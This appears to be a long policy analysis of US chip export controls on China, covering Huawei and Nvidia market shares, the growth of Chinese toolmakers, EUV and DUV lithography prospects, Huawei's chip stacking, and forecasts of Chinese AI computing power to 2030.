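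Even the demanding uses may need few chips by commercial standards. The DeepSeek model in the laboratory's request has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and would fit on two H100s. On the assumptions used above, about 510 H200s could give 10,000 officers an R1 agent each. A government that put its military first could find that many chips even during a severe national shortage. Processing continuous video and radar data from thousands of sensors could take far more, but the published requests give no total. For language models, though, the shortage probably affects the PLA more by limiting the quality of the commercial models it can adopt than by limiting the chips it can buy.

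## Do the controls slow China's chip industry or speed its independence?

The controls have probably done both. Chinese factories make fewer and weaker processors than they could with EUV machines and unrestricted foreign memory. But Chinese companies that sell chips and the simpler manufacturing tools have won customers who would otherwise have bought from abroad. It is unclear whether these gains will outweigh the losses, because nobody has measured how much faster the Chinese suppliers are growing than they would without the controls.

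### How both claims can be true

The controls could slow China's chip industry by limiting its supply of machines. A factory that cannot buy the best ones needs more steps to make a chip, wastes more silicon and reaches each new generation later.

The argument for acceleration is that the controls increase demand for Chinese technology. A Chinese factory has little reason to try an unproven local etching machine while it can buy a reliable American one. If it loses access to the American machine, or fears that it will, it buys the local one. The local toolmaker then earns revenue and gets a working production line on which to find and fix faults. Similarly, an AI developer that cannot get Nvidia's chips has to make Huawei's software work.

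Delay begins when shipments stop or stockpiles run out, while this kind of learning takes years. Suppose the controls cut Chinese output to a fraction s of what it would have been but raise its yearly growth rate from g₀ to g₁. Output then returns to the level it would have reached without controls after

years = ln(1/s) / ln((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₀))

If the controls halve China's chip output but raise its growth from 30% to 40% a year, output takes about nine years to reach the level it would have had without them. If they raise growth to 60%, it takes a little over three years. These numbers are only illustrations, but the catch-up time depends heavily on the difference in growth rates.

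Chinese developers buy more chips from Huawei because export controls deny them Nvidia's best ones. But the controls also deny Huawei EUV machines and foreign memory, so it cannot make enough chips for them.

### The evidence for delay

SMIC reached 7 nm production in 2022 and was still selling a third-generation 7 nm process in 2026. CFR points out that Nvidia last used 7 nm technology for the A100 of 2020. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's switch to domestic suppliers, but accepts that they have effectively kept Chinese factories from going beyond 7 nm.

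IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make processors at 7 nm or finer in 2025, after adjusting for transistor density. It also cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's Ascend chips worked, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If 12.5% of Huawei's chips and 60% of Nvidia's worked, the gap would grow to between 170 and 180 times.

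Those yield figures are the least certain part of the calculation, and they predate the Ascend 950, which has smaller dies. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the yield for 400-square-millimetre dies would be about 35%, and the gap would be a little over 60-fold.

Huawei's phone chips lost transistor density when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC. This is stronger evidence that the controls slow China's chip industry than the fall in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, which partly reflects Nvidia's growth, much of it due to demand outside China.

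CSIS also mentions that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the United States imposed its controls. But the United States issued the nationwide rules only on 7 October, so they can explain little of the fall.

Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Kirin 9030 teardown, concludes that the controls made every step much harder and more expensive for China's chip industry but did not stop it. SMIC has nevertheless licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, and Huxiu expects the controls to become less effective as this knowledge spreads.

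### What Huawei's market share leaves out

Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (AP, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*). In the first half of 2026 it was 34% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). The table compares the number of AI chips each supplier shipped.

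| Supplier | Average half-year in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,100,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 406,000 | 572,000 |
| All others | about 490,000 | about 750,000 |
| Total | about 2,000,000 | about 2,000,000 |

Huawei and the smaller suppliers shipped more chips, but only about enough to replace the ones Nvidia no longer sold. Huawei's share rose from 20% to 28%. If Nvidia had sold as many chips as it did in 2025, and the other suppliers had shipped as many as they actually did, Huawei's share would have been about 24%, so roughly half of its gain came from Nvidia's decline.

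Domestic suppliers have a 100% share of a market closed to foreign chips, however few chips they make. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41%. Without Nvidia's 2.2 million, the Chinese companies' share would have been 92%, but China would have had less than half as many new AI chips.

Chip counts also don't measure computing power. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether it counted advanced chips such as the B300, according to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia's 678,000 chips added about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were H20s, or 1.7 million if all were B300s. Huawei's chips added about 340,000, assuming they matched the average speed of its 2026 production. Nvidia's true figure is probably much closer to 100,000, since it is not allowed to sell the B300 in China and few H200s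 had arrived by then. But a few tens of thousands of smuggled B300s would be enough to double that.

Chinese developers also still prefer Nvidia's chips for training leading models. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia dominates this work even though domestic suppliers have more than half of China's AI chip market.

Cambricon shows how quickly protected demand can help a small supplier. According to Fortune (2025), its revenue grew roughly 44-fold in the first half of 2025, and Nvidia then reported a quarter with no H20 sales to China. The loss of the H20 cannot explain all of that growth, because Washington did not halt sales until April. A year later, Cambricon had only 5% of the market.

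### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

Chinese companies supplied 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls, according to CSIS. CSIS says their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. China's target for 2025 was 30%.

Whether China met that target depends on how one measures it. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) gives the same rise from 25% to 35%, measured by the number of machines installed. By value, Chinese tools made up only about 23% of purchases in 2025, because factories still buy the most expensive machines abroad.

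The 35% is also more likely to cover machines installed during the year than every machine in China's factories, which is how 이 describes it. If factories had added a fifth to their stock of machines in a year, 85% of the new ones would have had to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share of the total by ten percentage points.

Factories in mainland China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026). If 23% of that went to Chinese suppliers, they received about $11 billion and foreign suppliers $38 billion. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were often still growing, but much more slowly than they would have if Chinese factories had not been replacing American machines.

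Etching and deposition are useful specialities for a country without EUV, since multipatterning needs many more of both steps. But CSIS thinks the gains probably came mainly from factories making older kinds of chips. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. Chinese factories can still legally import many tools for such work, so lack of access to foreign tools cannot be the main reason they buy Chinese ones. CSIS points to fear of future controls, government pressure and the improving quality of Chinese products.

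The toolmakers' accounts for 2026 are mixed. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) covers ten listed companies. Nine increased their revenue in the first half of the year, by between 13.9% and 49.1%, but their profit margins mostly did not improve. Naura's revenue grew by 15% over nine months but by only 1.3% in the third quarter, according to 张. Its gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4%, partly because it gave discounts to large customers to win market share.

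Naura grew more slowly than the world market, where equipment shipments rose by 23% in the year to the second quarter. But sales figures lag behind orders, because a customer may test a new machine for three months to two years before accepting it. AMEC, which makes etching and deposition machines, has more than 18 billion yuan of orders, with deliveries booked into the first half of 2027.

Korean suppliers provide only about 20% of the machines in South Korea's chip factories, according to 이, yet the country leads the world in memory chips. Getting a high share of its machines from domestic suppliers makes a country less vulnerable to foreign controls, but it does not mean that its factories make better chips.

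### How much of this is Beijing's doing?

China began its largest programme of support for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the American controls covered the whole country. CSIS estimates that the programme has received $150 billion of public money. It aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the chips used in China by 2025, but they supplied about 30%.

CSIS argues that government funding created domestic suppliers and the controls then gave them customers. The timing is consistent with this, since domestic toolmakers still had a small market share in 2021 after seven years of support. But new machines take years to develop, so some of the later growth would probably have happened without the controls.

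Beijing has also created demand for Chinese chips by restricting imports. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom companies to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. In September 2025 it barred companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to Fortune (2025). The ban may have cost Nvidia little, because Chinese customers had already questioned the chip's value. Some reports found it slower at AI work than a cheaper Nvidia chip sold on the black market, according to RANE's *China's Chip Advances Increase Beijing's Leverage in Talks With the U.S* (2025).

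Chinese officials have objected to the American controls rather than presenting them as a help to their industry. In the same month, the Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation into whether American trade policy discriminates against Chinese chipmakers. Chinese negotiators have also asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

State media are more optimistic. In the *Global Times* article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, Zhang (2026) writes that tighter American controls are speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), published in the same newspaper five days earlier, cited industry observers who called the move to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its rules. If the observers are right, tightening the rules now would add little to Chinese companies' motivation.

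The companies give more ordinary reasons for their results. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed this to demand for AI-related products such as specialty memory and controller chips, which are much simpler to make than AI processors. CXMT's revenue was seven times that of a year earlier. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, credited increased production and higher memory prices during a supply shortage. That shortage would have helped CXMT even without export controls.

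### Would selling Nvidia chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that export controls push its Chinese customers to Huawei. DW reports that Huang has called the controls "a failure" because Chinese companies turned to local suppliers. In April 2026 he said that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, selling to China deprives Huawei of revenue and keeps Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips.

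IFP considered this argument when Washington was deciding whether to allow sales of the B30A, a version of the B300 with one processor die instead of two. The B30A would have had half the performance at about half the price, so Chinese companies could have matched an American cluster by buying twice as many chips. IFP estimated that this would have cost only about 20% more. The Trump administration did not approve the B30A, but it later allowed sales of the older H200.

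IFP mainly objects that Huawei's production depends on its supply of machines and memory, and that Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. Nvidia's chips would therefore add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's output. IFP also expected Beijing to reserve some customers for Chinese suppliers, whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell. CFR made a similar case against H200 sales. It calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028.

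The table shows IFP's estimates of how B30A sales would have affected the computing power each country acquired in 2026. IFP assumes that Nvidia could increase production to meet some of the Chinese demand.

| Scenario | China's new computing power (B300-equivalents) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 167,000 | 31 to 1 |
| No exports, some smuggling | about 440,000 | 12 to 1 |
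| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | about 1.3 million | 4 to 1 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | about 2.1 million | 2.4 to 1 |

IFP's figure for Chinese production now looks low. If Chinese companies make 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, the lead without exports or smuggling would be about 18:1 by IFP's conversion between chips, rather than 31:1. But selling China 26% of Nvidia's planned output would still reduce the lead to less than 4:1.

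The prices of Huawei's chips support IFP's claim about output. Huawei could hardly have raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months if it had been struggling to find buyers. But the increases also show how competition from Nvidia could hurt Huawei even if it sold the same number of chips. They bring in an additional 4 to 8 billion yuan (roughly $0.6 to $1.2 billion) for every 100,000 chips sold. Some of this pays for more expensive memory, but Huawei can invest the rest in better chips.

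IFP's argument about output also does not address software. Chinese developers might not bother to improve Huawei's programming tools if they could buy enough H200s.

Beijing's response to the H200 raises problems for both sides. CFR thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, and IFP expected such restrictions to be brief or limited. But Beijing kept blocking most H200 imports after Washington approved them, even though Chinese companies were short of chips. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but it may also agree with Huang that imports would weaken Huawei. Either way, Nvidia cannot keep China dependent on its chips if Beijing does not let them in.

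### Why late and partial controls are hard to judge

In September 2023, shortly after Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing. But SMIC made the chip with immersion DUV machines, most of which ASML could still sell to China at the time, so its success is weak evidence of what an early ban on those machines would have done.

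IFP notes that China still has no share of the market for these machines and that ASML can sell the less advanced NXT:1980 to most Chinese buyers. It therefore recommends banning all immersion DUV exports, which it thinks would limit Huawei more than competition from Nvidia would.

Stockpiles make the controls look weaker at first, as Huawei's stocks of TSMC dies and Korean memory did in 2025. Stockpiling can also exaggerate the growth of Chinese toolmakers. In 2024, several American and allied toolmakers earned well over 40% of their revenue from China as factories there bought ahead of further restrictions. For example, if factories normally buy 80 foreign machines and 20 Chinese ones a year, but buy 20 of next year's foreign machines early, they will need only 60 next year. The Chinese share will then rise from its usual 20% to 25%, even though Chinese toolmakers sell no more machines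 than before.

A fair test would compare today's China with one that had the same subsidies, the same wish for independence and the same AI boom, but free access to foreign machines, factories and memory. In that world, Huawei would probably still use TSMC, as it did until 2020, and Chinese developers would almost certainly have more computing power. SMIC would probably have EUV machines, since the Dutch government had already licensed one for a Chinese customer. But it might make fewer advanced chips, because Huawei's orders would go to TSMC. The controls could therefore have increased SMIC's advanced production while reducing the computing power available in China.

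Researchers could partly test whether the controls caused Chinese toolmakers' growth by comparing types of machines. If the controls were the main cause, the toolmakers should have gained most where the controls are strictest. Yet their share remains low in lithography and has risen most in etching and deposition, where machines are easier to develop. A better test would compare sales of restricted and unrestricted machines that are similarly hard to develop, before and after each rule.

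Huawei's output will be easier to interpret once its stockpiles of foreign components are gone. Epoch AI projects that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone would support just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028. If Huawei made several times that number without using smuggled memory or switching to slower types of memory, that would be strong evidence that Chinese suppliers were catching up faster than expected. It would not prove that the controls were the reason.

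## When could China overcome the manufacturing limit?

China probably won't have its own EUV machines ready for volume production before the second half of the 2030s, though a prototype in Shenzhen might make its first working chips by about 2030. Until then, Chinese companies can get more computing power by using domestic DUV machines, adding memory, and stacking chips on top of one another. In an optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be more than ten times what it is now but still far below Nvidia's.

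### What an EUV machine has to do

According to TechCentral.ie, ASML's machines make EUV light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. Each hit turns the tin into a hot plasma that gives off light, which a curved mirror collects. ASML and its laser supplier Trumpf raised the power of this light from less than 100 watts to several hundred, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML’s EUV Tools Have A Throughput Problem*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the current power at roughly 600 watts.

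The machine needs so much power because it loses most of the light on the way to the wafer. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask that carries the pattern is a mirror too. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of light at this wavelength, so after ten reflections less than 3% is left. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth, because small bumps scatter the light and blur the pattern.

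The mask and the wafer both move during each exposure, and the machine has to keep them aligned to about a nanometre. The resist on the wafer has to form sharp edges with very little light. A separate machine, called a coater track, applies and develops the resist. The chief executive of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, says his company supplies all the tracks used in EUV production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

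The mirrors seem to be the hardest part to copy. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* reports that only Germany's Zeiss can make them precisely enough. Chinese researchers have made more visible progress with light sources, but theirs are still weak:

| Chinese light source | Reported result | ASML's level or commercial requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team, solid-state laser and tin | 3.42% of the laser's energy becomes EUV light | About 5.5% |
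| Harbin Institute of Technology, electrical discharge | About 100 watts | About 600 watts |
| Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up | Over 15 watts | About 600 watts |

Suppose an ASML machine takes 16 seconds per wafer and spends ten of them exposing it with a 600-watt source. With a 100-watt source, the exposure would take 60 seconds, and the machine would finish about 55 wafers an hour instead of 225. With 15 watts it would finish nine. An immersion DUV machine that needs three or four exposures per layer can finish that layer on 74 to 98 wafers an hour. A Chinese EUV machine would therefore need about 140 to 200 watts to match that speed, although it would avoid many of the other steps in multipatterning.

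Langdao Silex showed its prototype EUV light source in October 2026. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese and it needs another three to five years to commercialise the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* says the only EUV machine delivered with a discharge source went to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. ASML chose the more complicated laser method because it gives much more light. TechInsights called China's discharge source a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. The 100 watts reported from Harbin would be about a sixth of ASML's level, so either the source has improved or the two estimates measure power differently.

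### What is known about the Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had finished an EUV prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025).

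Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering their old employer's designs and worked under false names to keep the project secret. China began recruiting such specialists in 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits included Lin Nan, the former head of light-source technology at ASML. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers.

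The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Using them is a sensible way to learn how the machine works, but China cannot build many machines from salvaged parts. Even if the prototype makes a chip in 2028, Chinese suppliers will still have to learn to make the parts.

Some accounts went further than Reuters' findings. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) described a machine capable of producing powerful AI chips, but nobody has yet shown that it can. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) gave 2028 as the target for mass production, which is much harder than getting working chips from one prototype.

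Chinese ministries and Huawei did not respond to questions about the project at the time, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. In October 2026, Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV machines but gave no timetable (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)).

Chinese announcements about EUV warrant caution. In March 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that publicity about prototypes may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National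 University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. These motives apply less to the Shenzhen machine, which China kept secret.

### Is ASML's history a fair guide?

ASML shipped its first EUV test machines in 2006, a pre-production model in 2010 and its first model designed for production in 2013. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume in 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype of early 2025 is about as good as ASML's machines of 2006, and China takes the same 13 years, Chinese chipmakers would begin using EUV in volume in 2038.

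Analysts at the bank UBS put China further back, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They compare China's present abilities with ASML's in 2004, about 15 years before EUV entered mass production. At ASML's pace, China would reach that stage around 2041, though UBS says only that China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade. UBS bases its more hopeful observations on a surge in Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers, but a patent doesn't show that a machine can run reliably in a factory.

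AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history in two ways. One method adds the time ASML took to mature a technology to the date when China began developing it. The other matches China's best current machine with an old ASML model and counts how long ASML took to advance from there. Because the dates are uncertain, the forecast gives an earliest and a latest year and uses the midpoint as its median.

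China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. ASML spent years not knowing whether EUV would ever be practical, while Chinese engineers already know that it works and which of the competing light sources succeeded. They can also take apart finished machines and learn from people who built them. But ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, and test its machines with the world's best chipmakers. China has to develop many of its own suppliers at the same time, and export controls limit what it can buy from the existing ones.

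The forecasts also depend on what counts as success. TSMC would not buy a slow, expensive EUV machine, but Beijing might pay for one. A 100-watt machine that exposed 55 wafers an hour and ran half the time could finish about 2,000 wafers a month if each needed ten EUV layers. Ten such machines could process 20,000 wafers a month, as many as SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's AI chips to need in 2026. China could therefore benefit from EUV some years before it had a machine that anyone else would buy. This assumes the mirrors and positioning system work well enough to give acceptable yields, and there is less public evidence about them than about any other part of the project.

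Expert forecasts differ less than the headlines suggest. Ahn told The Star that a one-off demonstration of a Chinese EUV system is possible, but doubts that China will have a viable machine within a decade. Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University said only that a Chinese ASML could emerge within a decade, and also pointed to China's DUV machines. TrendForce reported his view under the much more optimistic title *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026). A first chip around 2030 and volume production in the late 2030s would fit most of these views.

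### Why Chinese DUV machines protect more than they advance

Chinese immersion DUV machines are much closer to regular use. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital, builds them. The company took in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to send the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

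ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year and intends to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. Even if Aishengna meets its target, it will then make about 12% as many machines as ASML can.

The Chinese machine's design is also old by ASML's standards. TrendForce (2025) cites a comparison with ASML's NXT:1950i, from 2008, and says that SMIC might use the Chinese machine in 28 nm production by 2027. Making chips finer than 10 nm would take redesigned machines and several more years of work. In theory, the current machine could already make 7 nm or even 5 nm chips through multipatterning, but this depends on its speed and alignment accuracy, which Aishengna has not published. Analysts at JP Morgan said that building a few machines is very different from building ones that work reliably over thousands of wafers.

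The machines are also not fully Chinese. Many important components come from Japan, and late deliveries limited production to about five machines this year. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If Aishengna depends on lenses from old or diverted ASML machines, it will struggle to make 20 machines a year, and making 100 will be almost impossible.

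A factory also needs suitable resist, a coater track and a laser for each machine. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist. The best Chinese coater tracks suit 28 nm production. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype laser for 90 and 65 nm machines, but immersion machines need a better one. SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023 but has never put one into use, which is another reason for caution.

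These machines use the same 193 nm light as the ones SMIC already owns, so SMIC would still need multipatterning and could not make denser chips with them than with ASML's DUV machines. They would mainly be useful if the MATCH Act or a similar measure stopped ASML from servicing its machines in China, because SMIC could then gradually replace those that broke down. Chinese factories already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

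More lithography machines could still increase production, especially of memory. CXMT expects to process around 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and without EUV it has to make its finest memory layers by multipatterning. Even a mediocre Chinese machine would be useful if CXMT could not get enough from ASML, because memory limits Huawei's output this year more than processors do. But it would not fix CXMT's poor HBM yields, which also depend on stacking.

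Chinese DUV machines will have buyers even if ASML's are better, because since the end of 2025 factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years. AI Futures Project's median date for a commercially viable machine capable of 7 nm production is 2035, with a range from 2032 to 2038. China could meet UBS's forecast with machines for older chips, so it might do so years before it has a viable 7 nm machine.

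### Huawei's plan to stack logic

Huawei hopes to fit more transistors into each chip without waiting for EUV. Its method, LogicFolding, divides a circuit between two or more layers of silicon and bonds the layers face to face through very dense copper connections. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers can hold twice as many in the same area.

Huawei counts all the layers together when it gives the density of a folded chip. On this basis, it plans to raise the density of its Kirin phone processors from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which it describes as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Epoch AI notes that two full layers at the 2025 density would give at most 310 million. Reaching 400 million would therefore require denser layers, a third layer or both.

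These numbers are probably too high. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre in the process used for the 2025 Kirin, 27% below Huawei's figure. If the later densities are also 27% below Huawei's figures, 400 million would become about 290 million. That would still be well above the 224 million on the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, but Nvidia will have moved to a newer process by then.

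Folding can also make a chip faster or more efficient, because some signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip. Huawei reports 41% lower power and a 13% higher clock speed for its 2026 phone processor, though the chip can't achieve both at once. Huawei measured the power saving with the clock speed reduced from 2.75 to 2.5 gigahertz and the voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Those reductions alone would save about 39%, because the power used in switching rises with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage. According to Huawei, folding lets the chip do as much work at the lower settings as its predecessor did at the higher ones.

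Large AI chips are much harder to fold, mainly because a stack works only if both layers work. The table applies the yield formula to two estimates of SMIC's defect density. Epoch AI's example uses 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and SemiAnalysis estimates 0.14 for SMIC's 7 nm process, as cited by Tom's Hardware.

| Area of each layer | Stacks that work at 0.26 | Stacks that work at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
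| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 49% | 68% |
| 400 mm² (one Ascend 950 die) | 12% | 33% |
| 800 mm² (largest practical die) | under 2% | 11% |

These figures assume that the factory bonds whole wafers, so a good die may end up on top of a bad one. Huawei now tests small dies before joining them side by side, which gives it about 31 working two-die chips per wafer at the higher defect density. Bonding whole wafers would cancel the advantage of testing first. Two bonded wafers of 400-square-millimetre dies would yield about 22 working stacks, or 11 per wafer.

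Huawei could instead bond individual dies that have passed testing, and spare computing units would let it use some faulty dies. But Epoch AI says LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers. None of these calculations includes failures in the bonding itself.

Heat is another difficulty, because the inner parts of a stack are harder to cool and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor. Larger layers are also more likely to warp and harder to align. Huawei is therefore starting with phone processors, in which it folds only the most critical parts. It sells tens of millions of phones, which gives it a lot of practice. The first AI chip to use LogicFolding, the Ascend 990, should arrive in 2030.

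Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to stack two layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process in 2028, giving more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would have about 137 million in its single layer. Stacking would increase Nvidia's transistor density from about two times Huawei's to nearly four times before Huawei could use stacking in AI chips.

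Huawei's choice still makes sense given what it can buy. Export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding two layers. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Chinese companies also have long experience in packaging chips, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way. Stacks of three or more layers would depend more on restricted equipment for making connections through the silicon, and governments could also restrict the bonding machines. Huawei's plan would then face the same problem that SMIC has with lithography.

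Huawei also wants to stack memory directly on logic. At present, data enters and leaves a processor through connections along its edges. Doubling a chip's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge, so the number of computing units grows faster than the number of connections that supply them. Memory placed on top could connect across the whole surface. This could eventually ease the bandwidth shortage, but Huawei would still need enough good memory.

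### How much could China make by 2030?

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the share used for HBM could rise from 9% in 2026 to over 30%. Together, these changes would increase CXMT's HBM capacity about tenfold from its level at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI also considered a more optimistic case for the whole country. It assumed that by the end of 2030 Chinese companies would be starting 2 million memory wafers a month, compared with one published estimate of 1.4 million, and would use 30% of them for HBM. That is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. By a rough calculation, Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

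That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026, and between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making this year. It would transform China's supply of computing power, but would be only 12 to 18% of the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If Nvidia's output then kept growing at the rate projected for 2026 to 2028, it would exceed 400 million in 2030, and Huawei's output would be about 3 to 4% of Nvidia's, much the same as today. Nvidia may well grow more slowly than that, but Huawei would come close to matching it only if the optimistic case for Huawei held and Nvidia's growth slowed sharply.

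The optimistic case also requires a lot from SMIC. Epoch AI assumed that each chip would be an Ascend 980 with eight times the peak speed of a 950, making it equal to about four H100s. Huawei would need to produce 3 to 4.5 million of them. If transistor density rose by 20% and performance increased only in proportion to the number of transistors, each 980 would need about 13 dies of 400 square millimetres. At 62 good dies per wafer, Huawei would need 54,000 to 81,000 wafers a month, before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced lines to process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, including those for phones.

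Better circuit design or lower defect rates would reduce this requirement. If Huawei got twice as much computing from each transistor, for example, it would need only half as many wafers. Epoch AI's case depends mainly on memory, so a shortage of processor wafers could lower the real output. More Chinese DUV machines would also help, since SMIC could expand production without denser transistors, but it would have to pay for a lot of silicon and power to compensate.

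Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027, and a first wafer exposed by the Shenzhen prototype before 2028. The table adds milestones from the forecasts and company plans. Months of production at a known yield would be stronger evidence than a machine's delivery or a successful demonstration.

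| Date | Milestone | Why it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT publishes good production results from an Aishengna machine | Chinese DUV machines could replace ASML's |
| End of 2027 | Aishengna delivers about 20 machines | It has a dependable supply of lenses and other parts |
| 2028 (official target) or 2030 (thought likelier) | The Shenzhen prototype makes working chips | The light source, mirrors and positioning work together |
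| End of 2028 | CXMT starts 100,000 HBM wafers a month | Memory would limit Huawei less |
| 2028–2031 | China makes immersion DUV machines in high volume (UBS) | Factories could expand without buying from ASML |
| 2029–2031 | Langdao Silex sells a light source with several hundred watts | One major obstacle to EUV production would be gone |
| 2030 | Huawei ships the Ascend 990 in large numbers | Folding works for large, hot chips at acceptable yields |
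| End of 2030 | China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM | There would be enough memory for Epoch AI's optimistic case |
| 2031 | A Kirin chip reaches 400 million transistors per mm² by independent measurement | Huawei could keep raising density without EUV |
| 2032–2038 | China has a commercially viable DUV machine for 7 nm chips (AI Futures Project) | SMIC could sustain advanced production with domestic machines |
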